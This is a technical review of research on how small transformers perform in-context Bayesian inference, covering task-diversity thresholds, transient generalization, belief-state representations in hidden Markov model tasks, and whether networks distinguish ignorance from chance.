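After four observations, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to a wrong slope. At x = 3, it predicts 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly all of it from noise, although the true expected value is 0.9. The generalizing predictor gives 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.88. More data makes the memorizing predictor's predictions more certain but no more accurate, because Bayes' rule only compares the slopes on the list with each other, even though both fit the data badly.

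Real observations would scatter around 0.3 enough that, in about one case in nine, four of them would favour −1, usually by a large factor.

### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' network performed like the memorizing predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As they added training tasks, its performance moved toward that of ridge regression. Some of this shift is expected because a large enough set of tasks drawn from a normal distribution approximates that distribution well, so the memorizing predictor also approaches ridge regression. But the network approached ridge regression with far fewer training tasks than the memorizing predictor did.

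They then trained on more sequences while keeping the list of tasks fixed, first by using larger batches and then by training for more steps. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, this brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor, as one would expect when it gets more opportunities to learn each task, and performance on new tasks got worse. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and more training on the same list brought the network closer to ridge regression. Both ways of adding data gave the same threshold.

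Raventós and colleagues were surprised that the network matched ridge regression, because the memorizing predictor has a lower training error. At 32,768 tasks this is still true, and the memorizing predictor is still clearly worse on new tasks, so the two predictors remain distinct. Matching ridge regression gave the network a higher training error than necessary but better predictions on new tasks. They call this "non-Bayesian" in their title because the network's predictions matched Bayesian inference under a different prior from the one its training data came from. Every sequence was new, so a shortage of data cannot explain the mismatch, which must come from the network's limited capacity or from how training proceeds.

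One of the two simple explanations they tested is that the network memorizes the list imprecisely. They replaced each training vector in the memorizing prior with a small cloud of vectors around it, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred prior.

The other possibility is that training was too short. To test this, they trained a smaller network, whose threshold lies between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for four times as long. The threshold did not move. Below it, the network first approached ridge regression and then turned away. For lists of up to about 1,000 tasks, the training time before this turn grew in proportion to M^0.47. Above the threshold, they saw no turn. They take this as evidence that the network learns differently above and below the threshold, but acknowledge that no network can be trained indefinitely.

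The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows much faster, exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Adding layers to the small network raised the threshold.

Like the other early work on this task, the experiment scored only point predictions and did not measure error bars.

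### Networks that generalize first and memorize later

The turning point that Raventós and colleagues saw below the threshold is now called transient generalization. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had described it briefly, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.125.

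| Training tasks | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Went straight to the memorizing predictor |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then moved to the memorizing predictor |
| 182 and 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | Went to ridge regression and stayed there |

(Their threshold is far below 16,384, but their network, noise level and training schedule were also different. The location of the threshold is not a constant of the task.)

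To check that they were not imposing the two reference predictors on the data, Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at many points in training. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction seemed to track general progress in training. The second corresponded to the difference between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression, although the analysis used neither predictor.

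So at intermediate diversity, the answer to "which prior?" depends on when one stops training. A network with 64 training tasks could give sensible predictions on new tasks halfway through and confidently wrong ones at the end, while its training loss improved throughout. (Arithmetic tasks can show the reverse order, with memorization first and generalization much later.)

Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights, in which the cost of a solution after n samples is approximately

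n × loss + λ × log n.

The local learning coefficient, λ, acts as an effective count of the parameters the solution needs. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple but less accurate solution has the lower total until there are enough samples to favor a complex, accurate one. If the simple solution's loss were 0.001 higher and its λ were 10 lower, the switch would happen at about 117,000 samples. If the difference in loss were half as large, it would happen at about 248,000.

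Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by measuring how much the loss rises when a trained network's weights are changed slightly. For the networks that memorized, λ grew with the number of tasks and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the number where transient generalization begins, which fits the explanation. However, the estimates unexpectedly stopped growing above 32 tasks, which suggests that networks trained on more than 32 tasks memorized incompletely. The formula also implies that networks always switch from ridge regression to memorizing eventually, but above the threshold they never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons and leave the question open.

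### A formula for the shift between priors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. They treat training itself as Bayesian updating between two hypotheses, the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

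Here ΔL is the extra loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. The memorizing predictor must store the whole list, so its complexity grows with M. The first term is the accumulated evidence for memorizing, and the second is the penalty for its complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues convert the odds into a probability p and predict that the network's output will be p times the memorizing prediction plus 1 − p times the generalizing one.

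They tested this on three tasks. In "balls and urns", the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one, which extends the coin task to more than two outcomes. In the classification task, the network sees noisy items with labels and has to label a noisy copy of one of them.

| Task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor | Fit to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
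| Balls and urns | Compares the counts with the training urns | Adds one to each count and divides by the total | Rank correlation 0.97 |
| Linear regression | Averages the training vectors, weighted by fit | Ridge regression | R² of 0.97 |
| Classification | Recalls labels of similar training items | Copies labels of similar items in the prompt | Agreement 0.92 |

The constants α, β and γ are the only free parameters, and removing any of them made the fit worse. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to part of a grid of training times and task diversities from 11 training runs, and predicted the network's outputs on the rest. The figures in the table are averages over many such grids with different network widths, prompt lengths and dimensions. These results are impressive for a formula that uses no information about the network's weights.

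The formula also predicts when memorization overtakes generalization. Setting the log odds to zero gives a time proportional to (complexity penalty/ΔL) raised to the power 1/(1 − α). If α were 0.5, halving ΔL would quadruple the time, and the greater complexity of a longer list would increase it further. The time should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, and in the balls-and-urns experiments it did. As the list grows, ΔL shrinks toward zero, and on this account the threshold is the point where memorization would take longer than any practical training run.

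Wurgaft and colleagues accordingly dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. They found that the network moved closer to both predictors, and faster toward the memorizing one. Suppose its distances from the generalizing and memorizing predictors fall from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.3. It is now closer to ridge regression than before, as Raventós and colleagues reported, but the difference between the two distances has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1. The measurements are compatible, and the disagreement is about what would happen with further training. Wurgaft and colleagues think a reversal is likely in all their settings given enough training, but they trained for 100,000 steps and did not observe one at high diversity. Some of their networks also stopped moving toward memorization earlier than the formula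 predicts. Lowering the learning rate during training prevented this, but the result was sensitive to small changes in the schedule.

Another limitation, more important for uncertainty, is that the probability p depends on the training run and not on the prompt. Suppose p is 0.5 in the example with slope 0.3. The formula then gives an average slope of 0.64, halfway between the two predictors. But someone who considered both priors equally plausible before seeing the prompt would also update on its four observations, which are about 23 times as probable under the normal prior as under the two-slope list, and would get an average slope of 0.31. The formula has no such correction for a prompt that fits none of the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it only to prompts from training tasks and name unfamiliar tasks as an important next step, so it is unknown whether networks make the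 correction.

They also respond to the claim that these networks are "non-Bayesian", arguing that one should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. If training favours simple solutions and evidence accumulates slowly, the generalizing predictor can be the Bayesian choice even though its training loss is higher. This answer widens the range of behaviour that counts as "Bayesian", and it would be empty if the formula did not fix the preference for simplicity in advance with a few constants.

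### Why the early solution resembles the true distribution

A preference for simplicity does not by itself explain why the simple early solution matches a distribution the network never sees directly. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that training moves toward the memorizing predictor from the start, but the network first learns a truncated form of it that leaves out the finer details of the task list. This truncated form happens to approximate the generalizing predictor.

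The slopes in the two-slope list, −1 and +1, have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as the normal prior N(0, 1). A network that had learned only the mean and variance of its training slopes, and used them in the best linear estimate, would give 0.28 after the four observations, as ridge regression does. To give 1.00, it would also have to learn that no slopes lie between −1 and +1.

On this view, transient generalization is a form of underfitting. This can be consistent with Raventós and colleagues' finding that longer training did not move the threshold, because a network can underfit for reasons other than too little training time. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes two thresholds with different causes. The first depends on which solution the network learns sooner, since memorization slows down as the number of tasks grows while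 the general solution forms at about the same speed. The second probably comes from the network's limited capacity to represent distinct tasks and retrieve the right one. A capacity limit would explain why generalization becomes permanent above some level of task diversity, a question Carroll and colleagues left open. It would also fit the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

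The basic pattern also appears in models simpler than a full transformer. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a simplified model whose training can be described mathematically. The training loss always falls, but the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

### Spreading the tasks out instead of adding more

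All these experiments draw the training list from the same distribution as the new tasks, so a long enough list covers the whole space. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves part of the space out of training. The weight vectors all have length 1, so each is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks come only from a cap, the set of points within some angle of a chosen pole, and the test tasks come from the rest of the sphere. In the main experiments every sequence had a new task, so there was no list to memorize.

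For caps of up to about 120°, the networks worked well inside the cap and badly outside it. Above 120°, they worked about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135°. Exact inference under the training prior cannot work equally well everywhere, because that prior excludes every task outside the cap. Here too, the networks' success on unfamiliar tasks depended on their departing from the best predictor for their training data.

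Goddard and colleagues found nearly the same threshold in three dimensions as in ten, although a 120° cap contains only 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most of the surface lies near the equator. This suggests that the threshold does not arise only because the cap leaves out little of the sphere. Networks with two, three and ten layers also changed at about the same angle, so this threshold appears less sensitive to capacity than the one for the number of tasks.

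Specialization also helped when the narrow prior matched the task. Given only a few examples of a task inside a small cap, the specialized networks predicted better than ordinary least squares, which makes no assumptions about where the weights lie.

When Goddard and colleagues varied both the angle and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048), they found three kinds of outcome. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on all new tasks. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap handled new tasks only inside the cap, and those trained on many tasks from a large cap handled new tasks across the whole sphere. At the boundary of this last group, more tasks could partly make up for a smaller cap, and vice versa. The number of training tasks is therefore a poor guide to what a network can do unless one also knows how different the tasks are. Even wide coverage does not protect against every shift.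 Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on tasks orthogonal (at right angles) to all those in training.

### Recovering a model's implied prior

Comparing predictions can mislead, because different priors can give the same prediction but different posteriors. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and a single observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1, which implies that the weights add up to about 1. Under a normal prior, the posterior has a single smooth peak at (0.5, 0.5). Under a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives extra probability to weights at or near zero, the posterior mean is also (0.5, 0.5), but most of the probability is near (1, 0) and (0, 1).

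For the new input (1, −1), the output is the first weight minus the second. Both posteriors give an average prediction of 0, but the most likely values are near 0 under the first and near +1 or −1 under the second. Comparing only average predictions, as Raventós and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues did, would not distinguish the two.

The alternative is to recover the whole distribution over latent tasks by letting the model continue a sequence many times, as Aswadi and colleagues did for coins. They call the technique predictive Monte Carlo. For regression it works as follows:

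1. Start from a prompt, or from no examples at all.
2. Draw a random input, sample an output from the model's predicted distribution, and add the pair to the sequence.
3. Repeat this 56 times, then fit a line to the completed sequence by least squares. The fitted weights are one draw of the latent task.
4. Start again from the same prompt and repeat the whole procedure to collect many draws.

With an empty prompt, the draws show the model's implied prior, and with examples in the prompt they show its implied posterior. In the two-slope example, a memorizing network would almost always produce lines with slopes close to +1, while a generalizing network would produce slopes scattered around 0.28, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The method needs a network that outputs probabilities, so Aswadi and colleagues divided the range of outputs into 256 bins and trained on log loss.

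Both earlier findings held under this stricter test. As the number of training tasks grew, the implied posterior moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one. With 32 tasks, it moved toward the generalizing posterior and then back during training. The same happened for balls and urns and for Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one. For balls and urns with prompts of 16 draws, the shift with task diversity appeared in the implied posterior but not in the comparison of next-token predictions. The threshold and transient generalization therefore apply to the network's uncertainty about the task as well as its best guess.

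With eight training tasks, the network's implied prior in regression matched the list of those tasks. Its implied posterior matched the memorizing posterior for prompts from those tasks, but matched neither reference posterior for prompts from new tasks. The two priors disagree most on prompts from new tasks, which are also where a user would most want to know how certain the network is.

Aswadi and colleagues cannot say whether the network or the method is responsible. The network may depart from both kinds of inference on unfamiliar prompts. But the method also assumes that the model's predictions settle down as it extends a sequence, so that a long continuation determines a single latent task. A trained network may lack this property, which an exact Bayesian predictor has. When the recovered distribution agrees with a known posterior, that is evidence that the method worked. When it agrees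 with neither, the assumption has to be tested separately, and no computationally practical test exists yet. Attempts to check a similar condition for TabPFN have been inconclusive because they needed so many simulated continuations.

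## Secret mappings and hidden states: how exactly does a transformer compute probabilities?

In regression, the correct answer is a continuous distribution, which a network that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of tokens can only approximate. Agarwal and colleagues chose tasks with a few discrete answers, so that they could calculate every correct probability at every position. They call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels", after the chambers in which engineers test aircraft under controlled conditions. The two main ones are a secret mapping and a hidden Markov model. (The others are a regression task like those above and a test of recall.)

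### The secret mapping

For each training sequence, a program randomly pairs 20 input symbols with 20 output symbols, one to one. The prompt shows the pairs one by one, and the network has to predict each output before seeing it. Because no two inputs share an output, each pair rules out one answer for the remaining inputs. It gives no other information about them, so the remaining answers are equally likely.

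| Pairs seen | Answers left for a new input | Probability of each | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |

All of this uncertainty is epistemic, since someone who knew the mapping could predict every output with certainty.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 2.67 million weights. On 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of its predictions differed from the correct entropy by 0.003 bits on average. They summarize the accuracy on their tasks as 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, although some individual results fall outside that range.

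Entropy barely changes when probabilities that should be equal become slightly unequal. Suppose eight answers remain, and a network gives four of them 13.2% each and the other four 11.8% each. It has misplaced 2.8% of the probability, but the entropy is 2.998 bits instead of 3. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly and found that the network misplaced about 2.7% on average for new inputs. That is a good result, but less striking than an entropy error of a few thousandths of a bit.

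### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates a sequence of symbols from a state that the observer never sees. At each step, the state may change according to fixed transition probabilities, and then it produces a visible symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. The belief state is the correct probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far.

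Suppose someone flips one of two coins, A or B, and before each flip switches to the other coin with probability 20%. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 20%. After some flips, an observer assigns 70% probability to A and 30% to B. The next flip lands tails.

| Step | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the flip | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Allow for a switch | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.38 |
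| Multiply by the probability of tails | 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.062 | 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304 |
| Divide by the sum, 0.366 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Predicting the next flip requires allowing for another possible switch, which raises the probability of A to 0.30 and gives a 41% chance of heads. This prediction has an entropy of 0.98 bits, of which only about 0.07 come from not knowing the current coin. More flips never permanently remove this uncertainty, because the coin may have switched since the last flip.

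Agarwal and colleagues used a version with five hidden states and five symbols. They drew new transition and symbol probabilities for every sequence and put them in a header at the start of the prompt, so the network had to apply the update rule but did not have to work out which HMM had generated the sequence. Their descriptions of the task differ on whether the network predicted the next symbol or the current hidden state.

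A transformer with nine layers and 2.68 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits over 20 observations. Renumbering the hidden states, which changes the header but not the process, left the error about the same. In a separate comparison of architectures, however, the transformer's error was 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. The paper attributes this to a smaller model, but gives its size as 2.7 million weights, nearly the same as the first. The very low error therefore seems to depend on details of the network or its training that the paper does not identify.

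**Longer sequences.** The network had trained on sequences of 20 observations. Its average error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth in error as strong evidence that the network had learned an update rule that works at any position.

Averaging over the whole sequence obscures how steeply the error rises after observation 20. If each prediction uses only earlier tokens, as is usual in such transformers, the first 20 predictions are just as accurate in a longer sequence. Observations 21 to 30 must then have an average error of about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times that of the first 20. A network that repeated the same update at every step should not deteriorate so quickly. However, training never adjusted this network's learned positional encoding for the later positions, and that could cause errors even if the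 network had learned a correct rule.

### Was memorization impossible, and was this the first demonstration?

Memorization is "provably impossible" in these tasks according to the paper's abstract, but only "computationally infeasible" according to the main text. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible mappings, and the network trained on fewer than 10 million sequences (150,000 batches of 64), so it could not have stored the mappings used in the test.

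The network could have memorized the answers to all prompts that consist of one pair and a new input, because there are only 7,600 of them and each appeared more than a thousand times in training. Memorization is no longer possible once prompts contain a few more pairs.

The large number of mappings also doesn't make the task hard, because a network can get every answer right by giving zero probability to outputs that have already appeared and equal probability to the rest. These are the probabilities Bayes' rule gives, but the network never has to weigh a better-fitting explanation against a worse one. The HMM task does require such weighing, so it is better evidence of general probabilistic calculation.

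Agarwal and colleagues also present their work as the first empirical proof that such networks can realize exact Bayesian posteriors. Two earlier papers, which they do not cite, contradict this claim.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with exact Bayesian predictors on ten prediction tasks, including coins, dice and normally distributed numbers. LSTMs read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Their predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones.

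*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) included transformers and made the task harder by simulating a coin whose bias changes abruptly at unannounced times. After a long run of heads, a few tails may be chance or the first sign of a new bias, so the best predictor has to consider every possible set of switching times. Efficient exact algorithms exist for certain distributions of switching times, and the paper used two of them as references. On sequences of 256 flips, the best of ten training runs for transformers and LSTMs came close to optimal for both distributions.

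Their networks also had the exact predictors' weaknesses. When the switching times followed a different distribution than in training, the networks trained for one of the two algorithms were slightly more robust than the algorithm itself. Networks that had matched the algorithm more closely on data like the training data tended to be less robust.

Agarwal and colleagues add a task in which the rules of the process are in the prompt, a comparison of several architectures on that task, and an attempt to explain the calculation inside the network.

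### Networks without attention

To test whether attention matters, Agarwal and colleagues trained three other kinds of network. One was a plain feed-forward network, about the same size as the transformer, that received the whole prompt as a single input. The other two were an LSTM and Mamba, a newer design, both of which carry a memory of fixed size from token to token. The table gives the average entropy errors in bits.

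| Network | Secret mapping | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The feed-forward network failed on both tasks. Mamba, which has no attention, succeeded on both and beat the transformer on the HMM. So these tasks require some way of combining information across tokens, but it doesn't have to be attention.

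Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but can't follow a state that changes. This is hard to reconcile with the LSTMs of Genewein and colleagues, which followed a changing coin almost perfectly. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, found that simple recurrent networks, which also carry a memory from token to token, learned faster than transformers on every HMM tested and were at least as accurate. In these last two studies, the state changed by the same rules in every training sequence, so a network could store the rules in its weights. Agarwal and colleagues' LSTM may have failed because it had to read new rules from each header and apply them, rather than because the state changed.

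### Attention gathers evidence, feed-forward layers combine it

In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers suppress the hypotheses that the evidence rules out, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. In their account, attention selects the relevant information and the feed-forward networks do most of the arithmetic.

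Some of their evidence comes from disabling parts of the network. In the mapping task, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. In the HMM task, a variant trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits on sequences of the training length, but 0.56 bits on sequences of 30 observations and 1.79 bits on sequences of 50.

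The evidence for separate directions is weaker. Attention compares vectors called keys, and Agarwal and colleagues measured how close different tokens' keys were to perpendicular. The average absolute cosine between them, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors, was 0.052 in the mapping network. They give 0.082 as the value for random vectors with 192 dimensions, but the standard approximation for random directions in d dimensions, √(2/(πd)), gives 0.058, close to the network's value. For the HMM network, with 256 dimensions, the approximation gives 0.050 and the measured value was 0.061, so those keys were no closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be.

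In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) describe the division of labour in more detail. They trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3, a family of HMMs with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief update depends on the previous belief, so the natural way to compute it is one step at a time. But attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel, and a single layer cannot build on its own earlier results.

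Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only evidence. Older tokens count for less because the state may have changed since. With one choice of settings, a token's weight was multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. They predicted these weights from the HMM's transition probabilities, and the predictions closely matched the weights in the trained network.

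Adding corrections can give a different answer from Bayes' rule. Suppose each of two observations would, on its own, raise the probability of a state from 50% to 80%. Adding the two corrections gives 110%, which is impossible, while Bayes' rule gives 94% if the state has not changed between observations. In the trained network, the activations after attention matched the pattern predicted by adding the corrections, and the feed-forward layer then transformed them into the pattern of the correct beliefs. This supports the idea that attention gathers the evidence and the feed-forward layer combines it correctly, at least in a one-layer network.

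### Reading beliefs from the activations

A network could predict the next symbol well without representing the hidden state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small transformers represent it. The paper used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the activations in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to.

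Their example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit shows why this matters for uncertainty. An observer knows the pattern but not which of the three positions the sequence starts from.

- If the first two symbols are 0 and 1, the next one must be the random bit. The probability of a 1 is 50%, and the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric.
- If the first two symbols are 1 and 0, one of them was the random bit, but it is unclear which. The next symbol is already determined, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

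The output is the same in both cases, but the belief states differ. A network that represents belief states therefore has information that distinguishes chance from ignorance.

In the first main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a Mess3 process. The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners stand for the three hidden states. The linear readout recovered this fractal from 64 activations per position. It also worked when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the regression was not simply imposing the shape on the data.

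This process alone cannot settle the question, because its belief states are a linear function of the correct next-symbol probabilities, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. The readout might therefore have found only the network's coming prediction. (Balcells and colleagues also recovered belief states from six pretrained language models that they prompted with long HMM sequences.)

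The second experiment of Shai and colleagues avoids this problem. The process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the correct belief states (R² of 0.95), and were much less related to the distances between next-bit predictions (R² of 0.31). So the network represented more than it needed to predict the next bit. Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief states from the last layer alone, only from all layers together. This makes sense because the last layer needs to retain only what affects the next prediction.

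These networks sometimes keep information that is no longer useful for any future prediction. A post on the forum LessWrong, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, extends the work of Shai and colleagues by adding a random "coin" that influences the sequence for a while and then becomes irrelevant. The author expected the network to drop the coin's outcome at that point, but it could still be read from the activations. Removing it from the activations after that point did not change the accuracy of the predictions, but removing it while it still mattered sharply increased the loss.

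Making the network narrower did not by itself remove the useless information, probably because attention can recover it from the prompt at any time. When the sequence contained many such coins, narrower networks lost information about the oldest ones first.

Mikulik and colleagues had seen signs of something similar in LSTMs. An exact predictor for coin flips needs only the counts of heads and tails, so its state is the same after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads. They suspected that their networks had different states for such histories, since nothing in training rewards a network for giving them the same state.

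Networks discard some useless details. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on random walks on a grid. The first attention module discarded the order of the moves, which was irrelevant to prediction, but kept enough information about position and elapsed time to predict the rest of the walk.

Given these findings, a successful readout shows that the activations contain information about a quantity, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. In particular, a readout that distinguishes chance from ignorance would not prove that the network uses the distinction.

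### When the network must also identify the process

In the HMM task of Agarwal and colleagues, a header identifies the HMM that produced each sequence, but real text often has no such label. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaHMM, a benchmark that also leaves out the label. It contains 12,288 HMMs, each with 20 hidden states and 50 possible symbols, built from a shared set of parts, mainly cycles through the hidden states. A program picks one HMM to generate each sequence of 200 symbols, and the network receives only the symbols.

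One can still compute the posterior predictive distribution by tracking a separate belief state under each HMM. The prompt is most ambiguous at the start, when thousands of HMMs are still plausible.

Gagnon and colleagues trained transformers with 1.1, 2.0, 6.3 and 25 million weights and measured the divergence between their predictions and the correct ones at each position. The divergence was almost zero at the very beginning, rose to a peak within a short stretch, and then declined steadily as more of the sequence made it clearer which HMM had generated it. Larger networks had smaller errors in short prompts, but the peak remained at every size. Training on sequences of random length, which gives short prompts more weight, did not noticeably help.

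They suggest that the networks predict the first few symbols well by memorizing how often each short sequence occurs. This soon becomes impossible, since there are 2,500 sequences of two symbols and more than six million of four. After that, the network has to average over many HMMs, but a transformer has about the same amount of computation for an ambiguous prediction as for an easy one.

**The proposed remedy** separates the two parts of the problem. Instead of averaging over all HMMs in one step, the new system guesses a plausible HMM, predicts the next symbol as if the guess were right, and repeats this several times. Its prediction is the average. Gagnon and colleagues built it from an already trained transformer:

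1. They ran the transformer on a 100-symbol sequence, long enough to identify the HMM, and averaged its activations. The result serves as a description of the HMM.
2. They trained the transformer further to predict other sequences from the same HMM with this description in front of them.
3. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates random samples, to produce plausible descriptions from a short, ambiguous prompt.

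For the smallest transformer, this clearly improved predictions, and using more samples improved them further. With five samples, the 1.1-million-weight transformer did about as well as the ordinary 6.3-million-weight one. But these sizes don't include the diffusion model, which Gagnon and colleagues deliberately made larger than necessary. Its prompt encoder alone has the same number of layers and the same width as their largest transformer. With that largest transformer, the new system did worse than the original however many samples it used. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that the original was already harder to beat, and that the larger descriptions may have been harder to sample accurately.

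### Why the two sets of results differ

A shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation, because the MetaHMM networks were trained on 12.8 million sequences, twice as many as Agarwal and colleagues used for their HMM transformer.

The structure of the HMMs may play a part. Agarwal and colleagues drew all probabilities at random, and in random HMMs the belief state usually depends on only the last few symbols. Hu and colleagues found that transformers learn random HMMs easily, even with few layers. For HMMs built from cycles, where old symbols continue to matter, transformers needed more layers as sequences got longer, and transformers with up to seven layers failed on one variant even for short sequences. MetaHMM also uses cycles, but its networks did worst near the beginning of the sequence, whereas a problem with long memory should cause errors late in the sequence.

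The header is a more likely cause. When the HMM is given, the belief state consists of five probabilities. In MetaHMM, an exact predictor must track 20 hidden states for each of 12,288 HMMs, or about 246,000 combinations. The network must also store the possible HMMs in its weights.

Ambiguity alone does not make a task hard. After 12 pairs in the secret-mapping task, 8! = 40,320 mappings are still possible, more than three times the number of HMMs in MetaHMM, yet the transformer predicts almost perfectly because the list of used outputs summarizes everything that matters about those mappings. Similarly, the counts of heads and tails are enough to make predictions about a coin with unknown bias, although infinitely many biases are possible. No comparably short summary is known for the early part of a MetaHMM sequence. On this reading, transformers come close to the correct probabilities when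 a compact calculation can replace the average over hypotheses, and fall short when they have to compute something closer to the full average. One could test this by adding a header to MetaHMM, or by removing the header from Agarwal and colleagues' task, and changing nothing else.

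## Fixed answers mixed with random ones: does the model know which questions have an answer?

All the uncertainty in the secret-mapping task comes from ignorance, so the task can't show whether a network treats ignorance differently from chance. In 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues designed a task that includes both.

Each question is a string of bits. The first bit is a flag, and the others are an index that identifies the question. The answer is a single bit. For questions with flag 0, a program draws the answer at random once, before training, and gives that answer whenever the question appears. For questions with flag 1, it draws a new answer every time, so memorizing answers helps only with flag 0.

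A transformer with about 100 million weights was trained on prompts that contain several questions with answers, followed by one more question. In some prompts, the last question had appeared earlier with an answer the transformer could copy.

### Two reasons for answering 50%

If a flag-0 question never occurred in training, the network has no way to know its answer, and the right probability of a 1 is 50%. The right probability is also 50% for every flag-1 question, however long the training. An answer in the prompt separates the two cases:

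| Question | Probability of a 1 | After the prompt shows the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer, never seen in training | 0.50 | 1 |
| Random answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the entropy split, the unseen fixed question is like the coin that has either two heads or two tails, and the random question is like the fair coin.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the network on questions it had not seen in training. At first, the network gave both answers about the same probability, whichever flag the question had. When they put a copy of the question and an answer before it, the network copied that answer if the flag was 0, whether or not it was right, and did not change its prediction if the flag was 1. The log-loss argument predicts this result, because training included prompts with repeated questions and copying lowers the loss only when the flag is 0.

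### What the flag gives away

The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to use information in the prompt for one type of question and ignore it for another. It is much weaker evidence that the network can detect which answers it has stored. A network that had memorized nothing could pass the test by copying an earlier answer if the flag is 0 and outputting 50% otherwise. All the test questions were new, so the test also never compared a stored answer with a missing one.

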